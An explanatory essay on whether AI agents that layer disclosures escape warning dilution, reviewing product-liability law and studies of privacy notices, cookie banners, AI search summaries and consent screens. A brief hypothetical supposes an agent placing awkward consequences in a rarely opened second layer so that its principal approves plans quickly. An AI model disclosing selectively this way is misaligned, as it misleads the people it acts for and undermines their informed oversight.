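# Does warning dilution apply when an AI can layer its disclosures and answer follow-up questions?

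## What is warning dilution, and why might layering avoid it?

Warning dilution occurs when adding more warnings makes people pay less attention to each one or believe it less. A patient may be less aware of a dangerous side effect if a leaflet lists 30 side effects than if it lists three. Lawyers and regulators call giving too many warnings "overwarning" and have worried about it for more than sixty years.

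Warning dilution is now also a concern for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for people, such as moving files or changing settings. Before acting, an agent should give its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, some account of the consequences, but it can often foresee more of them than anyone would want to read. Unlike a printed label, it can mention a few first, provide the rest on request and answer questions. Whether this eliminates dilution depends on what causes it.

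### Where the idea comes from

Product liability law can require a manufacturer to pay for injuries its products cause if it failed to warn of the risk. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* explains that because a warning costs very little to add, leaving one out can look negligent even if it would have prevented only a modest number of injuries. As a result, labels tend to get longer.

Bexis, a lawyer who writes under that pen name on a blog about defending drug and device makers, traces the concern about warning dilution to a 1960 US House of Representatives report on labelling hazardous substances. In it, legislators predicted that if labels had to caution against even the most trivial ailment, consumers would come to disregard all of them, including those on packages that could do real harm. Twerski, Weinstein and colleagues (1976) gave the point its usual legal form, writing that warnings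 "must be selective" because pressing even remote risks on consumers dilutes the danger signal. In 1994 the torts scholar Howard Latin drew a different lesson from people's limited capacity to read, remember and follow warnings, arguing that a good warning is a poor excuse for selling a product that could have had a safer design.

Courts readily accepted the idea of warning dilution, but mostly as common sense. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a federal appeals court called the information costs of longer labels "obvious" and cited no measurement of them in the passage that later lawyers quote. The argument also usually comes from defendants, as Bexis acknowledges, and they want the shorter label to be found adequate. The cases therefore offer a plausible mechanism but little evidence of how large the effect is.

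### Three causes

The passages that lawyers quote mix together three problems. These need separating because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Items in a single notice compete for attention, which is what the *Cotton* court had in mind when it wrote that "each extra item dilutes the punch of every other item". In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) call this overload. They start from the psychologist Miller's estimate that short-term memory holds about seven items, and they show how easily a notice passes that limit. The Miranda warning, which American police give suspects before questioning, averages 96 words and in some versions runs to 408, while one researcher they cite put the most that a listener can process at under 75. Even with cues, people who had not completed twelfth grade recalled only 55.8% of the material.

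People respond less to a message they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. In 2001 guidance on medical device labels, the US Food and Drug Administration warned that repeated exposure to irrelevant or familiar alerts weakens the important ones. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a related problem they call accumulation, where the notices all differ but there are too many for anyone to read. They illustrate it with Chris Consumer, an imaginary man who reads every disclosure he meets in one ordinary day, including 3,350 words of terms before the sports scores and 2,023 words on privacy at the pharmacy. Cranor's *Necessary But Not Sufficient* cites an estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read, once each, the privacy policies of all the websites they visit.

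Trivial warnings also make serious ones less credible. People may read every line of a warning but no longer believe that warnings mean anything. The California Supreme Court feared "ultimate contempt for the warning process", and another court predicted that physicians would discount drug makers' warnings if they listed every conceivable risk. Physicians are trained to read such texts, so this cause of dilution does not depend on poor reading or a short memory. Clearer type and plainer words would not help with it.

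### Why a printed label cannot escape

A printed label is a static notice, meaning that its text is fixed, is the same for every reader, and can't answer questions. Each of these properties tends to make its list of warnings longer.

A printed warning has limited space, so every addition takes room from something else. When a plaintiff argued that a drug maker should print its warnings in languages other than English, the California Supreme Court replied that inserts might become so large that users could not easily find the warning in their own language. Shrinking the type or enlarging the leaflet to fit more text makes it harder to use.

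A warning label is hard to shorten because its readers differ. As Ben-Shahar and Schneider put it, "One can always imagine a disclosee for whom one more datum might help." They ask their reader to play the doctor and choose which of a drug's 26 listed effects to mention, among them heartburn, hives, hepatitis and a rupture of the stomach wall. The reader has to decide whether to favor the most likely effects or the most serious ones. They then reveal that the drug is aspirin. Asking patients what they want to know doesn't shorten the list either, since in one large study 76% wanted to hear about any adverse effect, however rare. Warnings also tend to stay on a label once added, because there is almost never a reason to remove one, while each new accident is a reason to add another.

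An episode from Chris Consumer's day illustrates the third property. He goes for a flu shot and gets a two-page form listing the risks, including death and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. His own concern is a rumour that a version of the shot is unsafe, but as far as he can tell, the form does not mention it. The form is too long for him and still lacks the one thing he wanted, and redrafting it cannot fix both faults for every patient.

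### Layered disclosure

Well before language models, privacy lawyers addressed the problem of the long list with layered disclosure, which puts a short text in front of fuller information. Everyone sees the short text automatically but has to open or ask for the rest.

Hunton & Williams, an American law firm, popularised the format for privacy policies through its Center for Information Policy Leadership, which also published directions for writing one. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues describe the design as a one-screen overview with standardised headings and a link to the full policy. Only the headings were standardised, and each company wrote its own text beneath them. By comparison, the full policies in the study ran to 2,586 words at IBM and 3,725 at Microsoft.

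Regulators liked layered notices. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the data protection authorities of the European Union's member states, issued guidance on how to write them, and Australia's Privacy Commissioner published one for her own office as a model for others. Richard Thomas, then the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner, called for layered policies based on research in which nearly 75% of participants said they would read privacy policies if companies designed them better, though people often ignore texts they say they would read. By 2005, Microsoft (for its MSN service), Procter & Gamble, IBM and JP Morgan had adopted the format. When McDonald and colleagues later tested it, few readers seem to have gone past the first page.

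Those notices were still static, with two fixed texts instead of one and no way to answer a reader's questions. An AI agent can answer follow-up questions that the principal asks in her own words after seeing the first layer.

Suppose a small clinic keeps its files in several cloud storage accounts, and the manager asks an AI agent to consolidate them into one. The agent foresees 40 consequences and tells her about three: links that staff have sent to patients will stop working, earlier versions of documents will be permanently lost, and the outside billing firm will lose access until someone restores it. It then offers to explain the rest. Most of the other 37 are minor, such as changed folder names and a day of slow search, but one is that the log of who opened which patient file will disappear with the old account. That would matter little to many organisations, but it could be the most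 serious of the 40 consequences for a clinic in the middle of a dispute over who looked at a patient's record. The manager would know about the dispute, but the agent might not.

### What layering relieves

Layering most clearly helps by reducing the competition between items. A list of three is well within Miller's limit of seven, unlike a list of 40. But only the three items shown first benefit. The manager had a small chance of noticing the lost log in a list of 40, but if it is in the second layer, she has no chance until she opens that layer or asks. Layering focuses her attention without increasing it, so it helps to the extent that the agent has picked the right three items.

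Layering also makes the agent's warnings more credible, as long as the first layer contains only items that matter. With the folder names out of sight, the manager has less reason to think that the agent warns about everything. But if its designers make it always show three items, it will include trivial ones on quiet days to reach that number, and she will learn to discount the first layer as people learned to discount labels.

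Layering does not address repetition as a cause of warning dilution. An agent that does 20 jobs a day and shows three consequences for each puts 60 items in front of the manager before she opens any second layer. She also receives notices from other sources. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, The Regulatory Review, 2015) gives a closely matching example. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used experiments to redesign its mortgage disclosure, and the new form did well in the laboratory. At a real closing, however, it is one of at least 50 forms the borrower receives. The manager could likewise overlook a well-designed first layer among so many notices.

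An agent that can answer follow-up questions also has less reason to lengthen its list of warnings. If the one reader who needs the forty-first item can get it by asking, the agent doesn't need to show it to everyone. This works only if the reader asks, and the manager will ask about the access log only if it occurs to her that a change of storage could affect it.

### Two expectations

Yonathan Arbel and Samuel Becher, law professors in Alabama and Wellington, are the most hopeful about what machines can do here. The law has long presumed that consumers read the contracts they accept, but they mostly do not. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, some scholars call this the no-reading problem, and companies that expect no readers have an incentive to write one-sided terms. Arbel and Becher argue in *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022) that language models can overcome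 this problem. Their "smart readers" would simplify legal language, adapt it to the person, interpret terms and rank the contract against others. According to an automatically generated summary on Arbel's website, consumers could also ask the tool questions about a text, but an aversion to reading might limit how many use it.

The two authors also warn that sophisticated companies could exploit the models, that the models could discriminate, and that judges and policymakers might become less vigilant too soon. In their later test, actual models shortened contracts by 49%, according to the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses*. The same cut would leave Microsoft's old privacy policy at about 1,900 words, which would help someone who meant to read it but probably not someone who didn't. A smart reader also works on a text that somebody else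 wrote, whereas the clinic's agent reports on its own plan. The hope that a machine will catch what the fine print hides therefore applies to the agent only if we also assume that it chooses its three items well and honestly.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect people not to use the disclosure, whatever its form. They argue that disclosure works only if somebody identifies the right information, the discloser supplies it, and the recipient notices, wants, understands and acts on it. An AI agent could help with several of the early steps, but the later ones trouble them more, because people often do not know that information exists or doubt that they need it. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, lists "full and summary disclosure" among the methods that regulators have already tried without success, which would include layered notices. They also doubt that plainer wording helps,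 since explaining complex facts in simple words takes more words. "You can't simplify your way out of this," Schneider told Legal News, in *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*.

Their position is narrower than those sentences suggest. In the 2010 paper they criticize standard, pre-packaged information that a lawmaker orders someone to hand over, and they say outright that they are not claiming disclosure can never work. They accept that the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to clean up. Craswell, in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, builds on effects like the restaurants' response, and objects that disclosure can improve what sellers offer as well as what buyers choose. An agent that must name the three worst consequences of its plan might likewise look for a plan with milder ones. The manager would not need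 to read the list for this to happen, but somebody would need to check it.

An agent that talks with its principal is closer to what Ben-Shahar and Schneider recommend at the end of their paper than to the pre-packaged disclosure they attack. They observe that people who face a hard decision generally look for advice and have little use for data, and that the difficulty is making sure the adviser is expert and serves the client. They also describe how many customers, after sitting through an insurance agent's mandated disclosures, let the agent decide and skip the disclosures the next time. The clinic's manager could do the same, which would spare her the 60 items a day but leave the access log to the judgement of an agent that may never have heard of the dispute.

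## Do people open the second layer?

When the clinic's agent shows three consequences and puts 37 behind a link, its warning about the access log works only if the manager opens the link. Researchers have studied this behaviour mostly with privacy notices. Some tested what readers knew after using a layered notice, and others recorded who clicked.

### Readers who knew what to look for

McDonald and colleagues ran the fullest comparison. Between August and December 2008, they recruited 749 internet users through craigslist and personal contacts, offering a lottery for $75 gift certificates. Each person got one of 15 privacy policies, with the company's name changed to "Acme". Six were companies' ordinary prose policies. Another six presented the same companies' practices as a Privacy Finder report, a bulleted summary in standard wording that software generates from a machine-readable policy.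 The last three were layered notices, two that Microsoft and IBM already had and one that the researchers wrote for the publisher O'Reilly.

Participants then answered four scored questions with the policy in front of them. Does the site use cookies? Does it link to a web form for leaving its email marketing list? May it share your email address with a company that might market to you? May it use your phone number for telemarketing? The possible answers were yes, no and "the policy does not say", so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

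Telemarketing was the hardest question, and few of the policies drew attention to the subject. Only 28% of people with a layered notice answered it correctly, which is worse than guessing. The figure was 39% for ordinary prose and 61% for the standardised report. Those averages cover different sets of companies, because only three had a layered version. The percentages of correct answers for those three alone, from McDonald and colleagues, are:

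| Question and company | Prose | Standardised report | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies, Microsoft | 96% | 98% | 86% |
| Cookies, IBM | 86% | 91% | 69% |
| Cookies, O'Reilly | 100% | 94% | 80% |
| Telemarketing, Microsoft | 41% | 67% | 16% |
| Telemarketing, IBM | 42% | 82% | 33% |
| Telemarketing, O'Reilly | 26% | 55% | 34% |

On this like-for-like basis, prose scores about 35% on telemarketing, so its lead over layering shrinks from 11 points to about seven. For O'Reilly, the layered notice did better than the prose. The standardised report still does far better than both. The cookie results are more consistent. Almost anyone could find the word "cookie" in a full policy, but IBM's short text mentioned cookies only to remark that readers could turn them off in their browser. The direct statement was only in the full policy, and nearly a third of readers got the answer wrong. On email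 sharing, the format made no significant difference.

The question about leaving the marketing list produced the most extreme scores. With O'Reilly's layered notice, whose short text included the opt-out wording, 92% answered correctly. Only 18% did with Microsoft's, whose short text also linked to the right page, but the link was labelled only "Web form", so readers had to click it to learn its purpose. IBM's layered notice scored 19% for a different reason. IBM's policy had no such link in either its layered or its prose version, so the right answer was "no", and even among people who read the full prose, only 29% got it right. They had trouble confirming that something was absent, which is hard in any format.

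These results are strong evidence about second layers because the researchers had told participants exactly what to look for, an advantage real readers lack. If the short text didn't contain it, the sensible next step was to follow the link to the full policy, but the low scores suggest that many people didn't. The clinic's manager is in a worse position, since nobody has told her to ask about access logs.

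Participants also rated the layered notices easier to understand than most policies, giving them 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.4 for each of the other formats. They were as confident that they had understood the layered notices as they were with the other formats. If the manager reads three clear consequences and stops, she will probably feel well informed.

The standardised report, which did best on the hard question, is normally layered, with Privacy Finder showing the most important points at the top and letting the reader expand the rest. Earlier testing had shown that people rarely expanded anything, so for this study the researchers put the whole report on one page. Some of those pages ran to about 2,000 words, far longer than a one-screen summary, but people still found more of the answers in them. Unlike the other formats, the report also had to state whether the company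 telemarkets, so the single page doesn't explain all of its advantage.

McDonald and colleagues conclude that unless a company can identify every topic its users care about and fit them all on one page, "the layered notice effectively hides information and reduces transparency". But they do not recommend that regulators dictate the format of privacy policies, since none of the three formats did well.

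The study has several weaknesses. The researchers did not log clicks, and inferred from wrong answers that people had stopped at the first page. Some may have opened the full policy and failed to find the answer, as most readers of the prose versions did. The timings are consistent with this. People with layered notices spent an average of 5.7 minutes on the telemarketing question, less than the 8.2 minutes for prose but a long time to look at one screen. The telemarketing result also depends on the scoring. Some policies left readers to infer the answer, and counting "does not say" as correct in those cases changes the result of the test for a difference between formats. The policies also date from 2008, and people who answer a craigslist advertisement are not a cross-section of the public.

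### Counting the clicks

Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler (2021), in *Bolder is Better*, logged the clicks of people who had no particular question in mind. In January 2020 they asked members of a German survey panel to try out a new fitness-tracking app and say what they thought of it. The app was fictitious, and the study was actually about its privacy notice, which was under 60 words long. After 2,274 people had browsed the app, the researchers tested what they remembered about how it handled their data.

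One group could read the notice only by clicking a link. A second saw the same notice alone on a screen, and a third saw it in four pieces at the bottom of the screens that described the related features. The notice described mild practices for half of each group and alarming ones for the other half. In the alarming version, the app listened through the microphone even after the user had closed it, shared unencrypted location data with advertisers, sent voice recordings to Russia and never deleted them, and passed on records of pirated songs. A control group saw no notice.

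Of the 652 people who had the link, 16 (2.5%) clicked it. After a correction for guessing, the link group scored 0.09 out of eight on the memory test. The embedded pieces raised the score to 1.10 and the separate screen to 2.24. Alarming practices disclosed on the separate screen also lowered trust in the app by 1.33 points on a six-point scale, compared with the control group. People who had the link trusted the app as much as those who had no notice.

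The control group's guesses help explain why an unopened notice is a problem. When people had to guess what the app did with their data, they were right about the mild practices more often than chance and about the alarming ones less often than chance. Ebert and colleagues take this to mean that people expect an app to behave well. If that holds for agents, the manager will assume that the 37 consequences she hasn't seen are harmless, rather than treat them as unknown.

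The hidden text was also short and would have taken about 12 seconds to read. A common excuse for ignoring privacy policies is that they run to thousands of words, and an agent's second layer could be much shorter. But people couldn't know the length of this text before they clicked, and past experience with such links would have led them to expect pages of legal prose.

The 2.5% figure probably understates what an agent could achieve. People in that study were paid 60 cents to test a demonstration and gave it no real data, whereas the manager is deciding about her own files. The link also didn't follow a short list of consequences that might have made them curious. Ebert and colleagues list higher rates from earlier research, including 20.3% of people invited to a survey, 25.9% in a shopping experiment and 26% of people asked to join a fictitious social network, but none of the 120 users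 of a fictitious search engine clicked. A designer might therefore hope that one person in four would open the second layer, but the other three would approve the clinic's migration without seeing the line about the log.

### Cookie banners

Cookie banners, the pop-ups in which websites ask permission to track visitors, often have layers too. They show what can happen when the writer of a notice gains from keeping something in the second layer. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, a study of the banners that followed the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) collected banners made by five leading suppliers from 10,000 popular websites. *Cookiescanner* (2023), which presents an automatic banner checker, describes an option that visitors could see only after clicking a button in the first layer. It says the practice is out of line with informed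 consent and connects it with a €150 million fine for Google.

Layout also affects what people choose. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) studied consent notices in the field in *(Un)informed Consent*. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, describes experiments with over 80,000 users in which placing the notice at the lower left of the screen, offering a simple two-way choice, and highlighting or preselecting options all had a relatively large influence on decisions. It also reports that 297 of 300 news websites used dark patterns, which are designs that trick or mislead people as they choose.

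The comparison with an agent is imperfect. A visitor who dislikes tracking can guess that there is a way to refuse it and look for it, but the manager has no similar clue about the access log. Also, most companies that run cookie banners want visitors to accept, while the agent is supposed to be on the manager's side. But the company that builds the agent may want her to approve its plans quickly. That would give the company a reason to have the agent put awkward consequences in the second layer, where they are technically disclosed but she is less likely to see them.

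### "Show more"

Google's AI Overviews use the same design. These AI-written summaries appear above the search results, with links to sources and more text behind a "Show more" button. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 60% of American adults said they read AI summaries in search results.

A Guardian investigation in February 2026, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found that people who searched for health advice saw no disclaimer with the first part of Google's AI summary. They had to click "Show more" and read to the very end, where the advice to consult a professional and the warning that "AI responses may include mistakes" appeared in smaller, lighter type. Sonali Sharma, a researcher at Stanford University, said the summary often looks like a complete answer, which reassures people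 and discourages them from clicking the button.

Google did not deny where the disclaimer was, but replied that the summaries themselves frequently tell people to seek medical attention "when appropriate". This reply has some merit, because people would soon skip a fixed disclaimer on every health search, while advice in the first layer to see a doctor about a particular symptom would suffer less from dilution. But it depends on the summaries giving that advice when they should. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, cite an audit of searches about baby care and pregnancy in which AI Overviews appeared 84% of the time and often lacked medical safeguards or warnings.

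The best figure for how many people click "Show more" comes from a small industry study. Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews* recorded the screens of 70 Americans as they carried out eight search tasks and talked through what they were doing. It reports that 88% of them clicked the button. They were probably more thorough than usual, because they were being recorded doing set tasks in a paid-for study. Still, 88% is far higher than 2.5%, and the button differs from a privacy link in ways that may matter. It continues a text that the person is already reading, on the same page, about something they have just asked.

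People who opened the text often read little of it. The median participant scrolled through 30% of the summary, and 86% skimmed quickly. Most would have missed a disclaimer in the last line. An agent's log of clicks on "show the other 37" would therefore overstate how many people had seen item 29.

Fewer people go on to check the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults from March of that year. About 18% of their 68,879 distinct searches produced an AI summary. People clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without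 one.

Google called the study's methodology flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. One reasonable doubt is that summaries tend to appear for questions, which people may settle without clicking. Chapekis and colleagues later found that the differences remained after they allowed for the length and wording of the search and for each person's habits, although they say that observational data can't establish the cause. Firmer support comes from an experiment by Agarwal and Sen, who studied 1,000 users for two weeks and found that AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026).

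Pew's 1% covers only visits to the first three sources. The researchers could see only which page a person visited next, so they did not count clicks on "Show more". A source is also a different kind of second layer, because people open it to verify or extend an answer. Someone who wanted to know the boiling point of water has no reason to do either.

The same caution applies to data on chatbots. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed American households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. Households visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% never followed a link from it during the study. But many ChatGPT sessions involved no web search, so there may have been no source to open, and tasks such as drafting don't need one. The figures show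 that people mostly stay inside the conversation, but not how often they decline to open a warning.

### Would the people who need it open it?

A defender of layering can accept all these numbers and reply that the relevant measure is how often people open the second layer when it contains something important to them. Most of the clinic agent's 37 items matter to hardly anyone, so most managers lose nothing by ignoring them. An average rate of 2.5% would be harmless if the 2.5% included everyone who needed to open the second layer.

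If few people open the second layer, it will reach most of those who need it only if they are much more likely than others to open it. Suppose that 1,000 clinics use the agent and that 20 of them are in a dispute that makes the access log vital. At an opening rate of 2.5%, 25 managers open the second layer. If managers in a dispute are no more likely to open it than the others, there is only about a 40% chance that even one of the 20 will see the warning. For 15 of the 20 to see it at the same overall rate, 75% of managers in a dispute would have to open the layer, compared with about 1% of the others.

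There is some evidence that people look harder when more is at stake, but the effect seems weak. In Growth Memo's study, participants scrolled on average through 52% of the summary for a health question and 46% for a financial one, compared with 34% for promotional codes. Growth Memo interprets this as a sign that people read further when a mistake would matter more. But participants scrolled through 54% for how-to searches, where the task was the low-stakes one of waterproofing a pair of boots. Yahoo's experience, which Ebert and colleagues mention, also suggests a weak effect. In 2002 about 0.3% of its users read its privacy policy, and the share rose to only 1% after a public outcry over privacy.

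The study by McDonald and colleagues is a less decisive test of this reply than it seems. Its participants knew what to look for, but they had no personal reason to care about Acme's telemarketing and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Someone who was already getting a lot of unwanted sales calls might well have followed the link. The reply is therefore plausible for people who know a subject affects them and can see that the second layer covers it. For example, a pregnant woman who is given a short list of a drug's side effects knows to look for a section on pregnancy.

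Having a stake in a disclosure is a much weaker prompt to open it when only the hidden item would reveal that stake. In the experiment by Ebert and colleagues, 315 of the people with a link were using the version of the app that kept listening after they closed it. They had more reason to read the notice than people whose app did not do this, but that reason appeared only inside the notice, and the two links looked the same. The clinic's manager is in the same position, because an offer to "show the other 37" looks the same to her as it would to the manager of a clinic with no dispute.

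## Do people read the short first layer?

Most people never open the second layer, so the most important information has to be in the first. The clinic's agent names three consequences in a few lines, and the case for layering depends on the manager reading those lines before she approves the plan. Studies of short consent texts give reason to doubt that she will.

One of the three consequences is that links staff have sent to patients will stop working. The manager first has to notice this warning among the other text on her screen, then understand it well enough to know which links will break. Only then can it change her decision, perhaps by leading her to postpone the migration until staff have sent new links. Researchers often don't separate these three steps, but people can notice a warning without understanding it, or understand it and still make the same decision.

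### A consent screen in four versions

Pearman, Young and Cranor (2022), in *User-friendly yet rarely read*, followed one consent screen through several redesigns. A large American health insurer was building a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their coverage and planned to store their data with Google Cloud. HIPAA, the federal law that regulates how insurers and healthcare providers share patients' information, would not cover the data there. The insurer therefore had to ask each customer to agree to a formal authorization before the first chat.

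The researchers interviewed three groups of six people. They asked each person to imagine having a painful ankle and to use the chatbot to find out what their insurance would cover. They did not mention privacy beforehand. The insurer's original design had one button for the authorization and another, labelled "View Resources", for an optional summary. Only one of the first six people opened the summary. The vague label was probably part of the reason, since one participant guessed it led to frequently asked questions and another thought it had something to do with the programmers.

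For the second group, the researchers rewrote both texts and showed everyone the summary first. Five of the six noticed without prompting that HIPAA would not cover the data, but several disliked having to read two documents. So for the third group, the researchers replaced the separate summary with a first layer that could hardly be much shorter or more prominent: three short sentences in bold, coloured type, in a shaded box at the top of the authorization. The first was a request for permission to share data with Google Cloud, and the last was "Data stored by Google Cloud is not subject to HIPAA."

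Online surveys then tested the screens on more people. In the first, 761 people each used one of the three designs to reach the chatbot and answered questions about what they had agreed to. Only 39.2% knew that Google Cloud would receive their data, and the redesigned versions did not do significantly better than the original. In the second survey, all 456 participants saw the shaded box, some in a version that said "federal healthcare privacy laws" instead of "HIPAA". This time 36.8% knew about Google Cloud, and the new wording made no significant difference.

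Across both surveys, 68.4% of people said they had skimmed the document, read only the headings or read nothing, while 13.6% claimed to have read all of it. Many also had mistaken expectations. In the second survey, 65.6% believed that HIPAA stops anyone from sharing health data without the patient's permission, which greatly overstates the law. Some interviewees thought the authorization was a promise that the insurer would not share their data, which is the opposite of its purpose. People who think they know what a notice contains have little reason to read it, and the clinic's manager could likewise mistake the agent's three lines for a routine request to confirm.

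### What people understand when they do read

In the first survey, the researchers then sent people back to the document, asked them to review it carefully and repeated many of the questions. The answers changed a great deal:

| Answer | First pass | After re-reading |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud would receive the data (true) | 39.2% | 79.1% |
| HIPAA would not always cover the data (true) | 20.9% | 59.1% |
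| Google Cloud employees could look at the data without further permission (false) | 21.3% | 53.9% |
| The data could go to other companies without a sale (false) | 19.3% | 38.1% |
| The data could be sold (false) | 28.1% | 36.0% |
| The data could be used for advertising (false) | 26.5% | 33.8% |
| "I would use this chatbot" | 63.1% | 43.6% |

The clearer wording helped only when people re-read the text, and it did not get them to read it in the first place. After re-reading, 73.1% of people with the second design and 65.3% with the third knew that HIPAA did not always cover the data, compared with 38.8% for the original. Ordinary careful reading would probably produce smaller gains, because these people knew from the first round of questions what to look for. Questions can also reveal answers. In the second survey, 51.5% got the HIPAA point right on the first pass, but the researchers had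 already asked them to explain the sentence that contained it.

False beliefs also became more common. Some came from a sentence in the insurer's original text, which wrongly suggested that third parties could use the data for their own commercial purposes. The researchers removed it after checking the contract. After re-reading, 56.0% of people who saw the original text thought the data could go to other companies, compared with 25.6% of those who saw the third design. But the mistaken belief that Google's employees could access the data grew whichever design people saw, even though the redesigned texts explicitly ruled this out. People may have learned that Google held the data and then inferred the rest from what they already thought of Google. One interviewee read the assurance that Google Cloud would not sell the data or use it for advertising but did not believe it, which would count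 as a misunderstanding in a survey.

More favourable evidence for short texts comes from the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a report on six experiments that this British organisation ran for the UK government between May and July 2018. It recruited 7,953 people to match the UK population in age, gender and region, and assigned them at random to different versions of a fictitious company's web pages. In five of the experiments, the main measure was the number of correct answers to eight questions. In the other, it was the share of people who opened a privacy policy. The main results were:

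| Setting and sample | Starting design | Change | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a T-shirt (1,812) | Link to terms | Four key terms shown with icons | Score up 33.9% |
| | | Four key terms as questions and answers | Score up 36.0% |
| | | Full terms in a scrolling box | Score up 26.3% |
| Joining a shop's website (1,832) | Link to privacy policy | "5 min read" label | Opening up from 16% to 33% |
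| Comparing pet insurance (1,867) | Summary paragraph | Explanations that popped up as people typed | Score up 8.9% |
| | | Summary points with icons | Score up 6.8% |
| | | Seven headings to click | No significant change |
| Social network (1,867) | 1,900-word policy | Icons added | Score down 7.7% |
| Mobile phone contract (2,442) | 1,440-word terms | Cut to 700 words | No significant change |
| | | 700 words with a summary table | No significant change |
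| Renting a room (2,442) | 1,000-word terms | Shorter words and sentences | No significant change |

The T-shirt experiment provides the strongest evidence for a first layer. People who saw four terms beside the box they had to tick got about 4.6 of the eight questions right, compared with 3.4 for people who had only a link. They scored 80.7% higher on the four listed terms and no lower on the others. However, most people with a link never opened it, so this mainly compares a short text with no text. People who could see the full terms in a scrolling box scored only about 0.3 questions lower than those with the short lists.

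The other results show that brevity is not enough. Halving the mobile phone terms barely changed the average score. Adding a summary table to the shortened version raised scores on the five questions it answered by 7.3% and lowered scores on the other three by 6.9%, so people shifted their attention without learning more overall. In the pet insurance experiment, the version most like a layered notice had seven clickable headings. People given that version scored 8.2% lower on the points behind the headings than people who could read the same points in an ordinary paragraph, though the difference was only weakly significant. A heading such as "how we share your data" gives no details until people click it, so an agent's first layer should state the consequences directly.

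The "5 min read" label doubled the number of people who opened the privacy policy, which suggests it would help if an agent told the manager how long its second layer takes to read. But it is unclear how much the label improved understanding. Scores rose by 13.7% overall, but they also differed between versions among people who had not opened the policy and so could not have learned from it. The Behavioural Insights Team suggests that this might be due to lucky guessing or differences in who chose to open the policy.

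Newer studies also find that layout affects people's attention and opinions more than their understanding. *Designing for Understanding* (Xiao, Wu and Jo, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 48 people, mostly students, as they signed up for a mock social network with a 2,000-word privacy policy. One group scrolled through continuous text. A second saw only section titles, which they could expand, and a third saw the titles with a one-sentence preview of each section. People with titles alone jumped around and skipped most, while those with previews read in a more orderly way. Layout made no significant difference to how well people answered the knowledge questions, and the average score was 63%.

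With about 16 people in each group, that study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its questions may also have credited people for things they already knew. For example, 87.5% were right about personalised advertising, which almost anyone would expect on a social network without reading its policy, but only 27.1% were right about two-factor authentication. People who looked at the text for longer tended to score higher, but that may be because more interested people both read more and know more. Participants were also poor judges of their own attention, since all three groups rated their carefulness at around five out of ten although their eye movements differed a good deal.

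In *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies*, Méndez and Such (2026) nearly removed the problem of noticing. They gave 454 people in the UK the real policy of either OpenAI or TikTok as ordinary text, an interactive table modelled on food labels, the same table with a link to the full text, an interactive diagram, or "scrollytelling", in which animations explain the text as the reader scrolls. Everyone had to spend at least 90 seconds with the policy and could consult it while answering eight true-or-false questions. People found scrollytelling clearer, more engaging and less demanding than plain text, but they answered about as accurately with it as with the other formats, apart from a slight advantage for one of the two tables. When people have to look at a policy and can check their answers, a better format seems to add little to their understanding. It might still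 persuade more people to look, but this experiment could not test that because it made everyone look.

### When people understand and carry on

Ben-Shahar, the critic of mandated disclosure, tested whether a clearer notice changes what people do. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), he and Adam Chilton asked 1,484 people for sensitive personal information on behalf of a fictitious company that said openly it would handle the information irresponsibly. Some people saw a conventional privacy policy, and others saw simplified versions, including a warning box that listed only the five most unexpected practices. According to a literature review by the Behavioural Insights Team, people who saw the box averaged 1.53 correct answers out of five, while the other groups averaged less than one. But people who saw the box gave up their information at about the same rate as those who saw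 the conventional policy.

This result fits the view that people don't care enough about privacy to act on what they learn, but it is stronger evidence that short warnings go unread. Even with only five items to read, people got more than three of the five questions wrong. Many had probably not taken in the warning, and a warning that few people take in cannot change many decisions. Ben-Shahar and Chilton suspect that people have gone numb to such notices.

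An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In 2007, Good and colleagues had 222 people in a laboratory choose whether to install fictitious programs that came with adware. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, 17% of people who saw only the long licence agreement cancelled an installation, compared with 56% of those who saw a short summary first. When the summary appeared after installation instead, 62% removed the program. A short text can change decisions, at least when it concerns something people are about to do and can easily back out of. The clinic's manager is in a similar position when the agent asks her to approve its plan.

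Decisions can also change for bad reasons. After people re-read the insurer's authorization, the share willing to use the chatbot fell from 63.1% to 43.6%. Many of those who became less willing gave reasons the document supported, such as the lack of HIPAA protection. But more people also held false beliefs after re-reading, and some may have taken the instruction to read again as a hint that something was wrong. In the mobile phone experiment, the summary table increased people's trust in the company and their confidence that they had understood the terms, even though their overall scores did not improve. An agent's neat list of three could likewise make the manager more willing to approve the plan.

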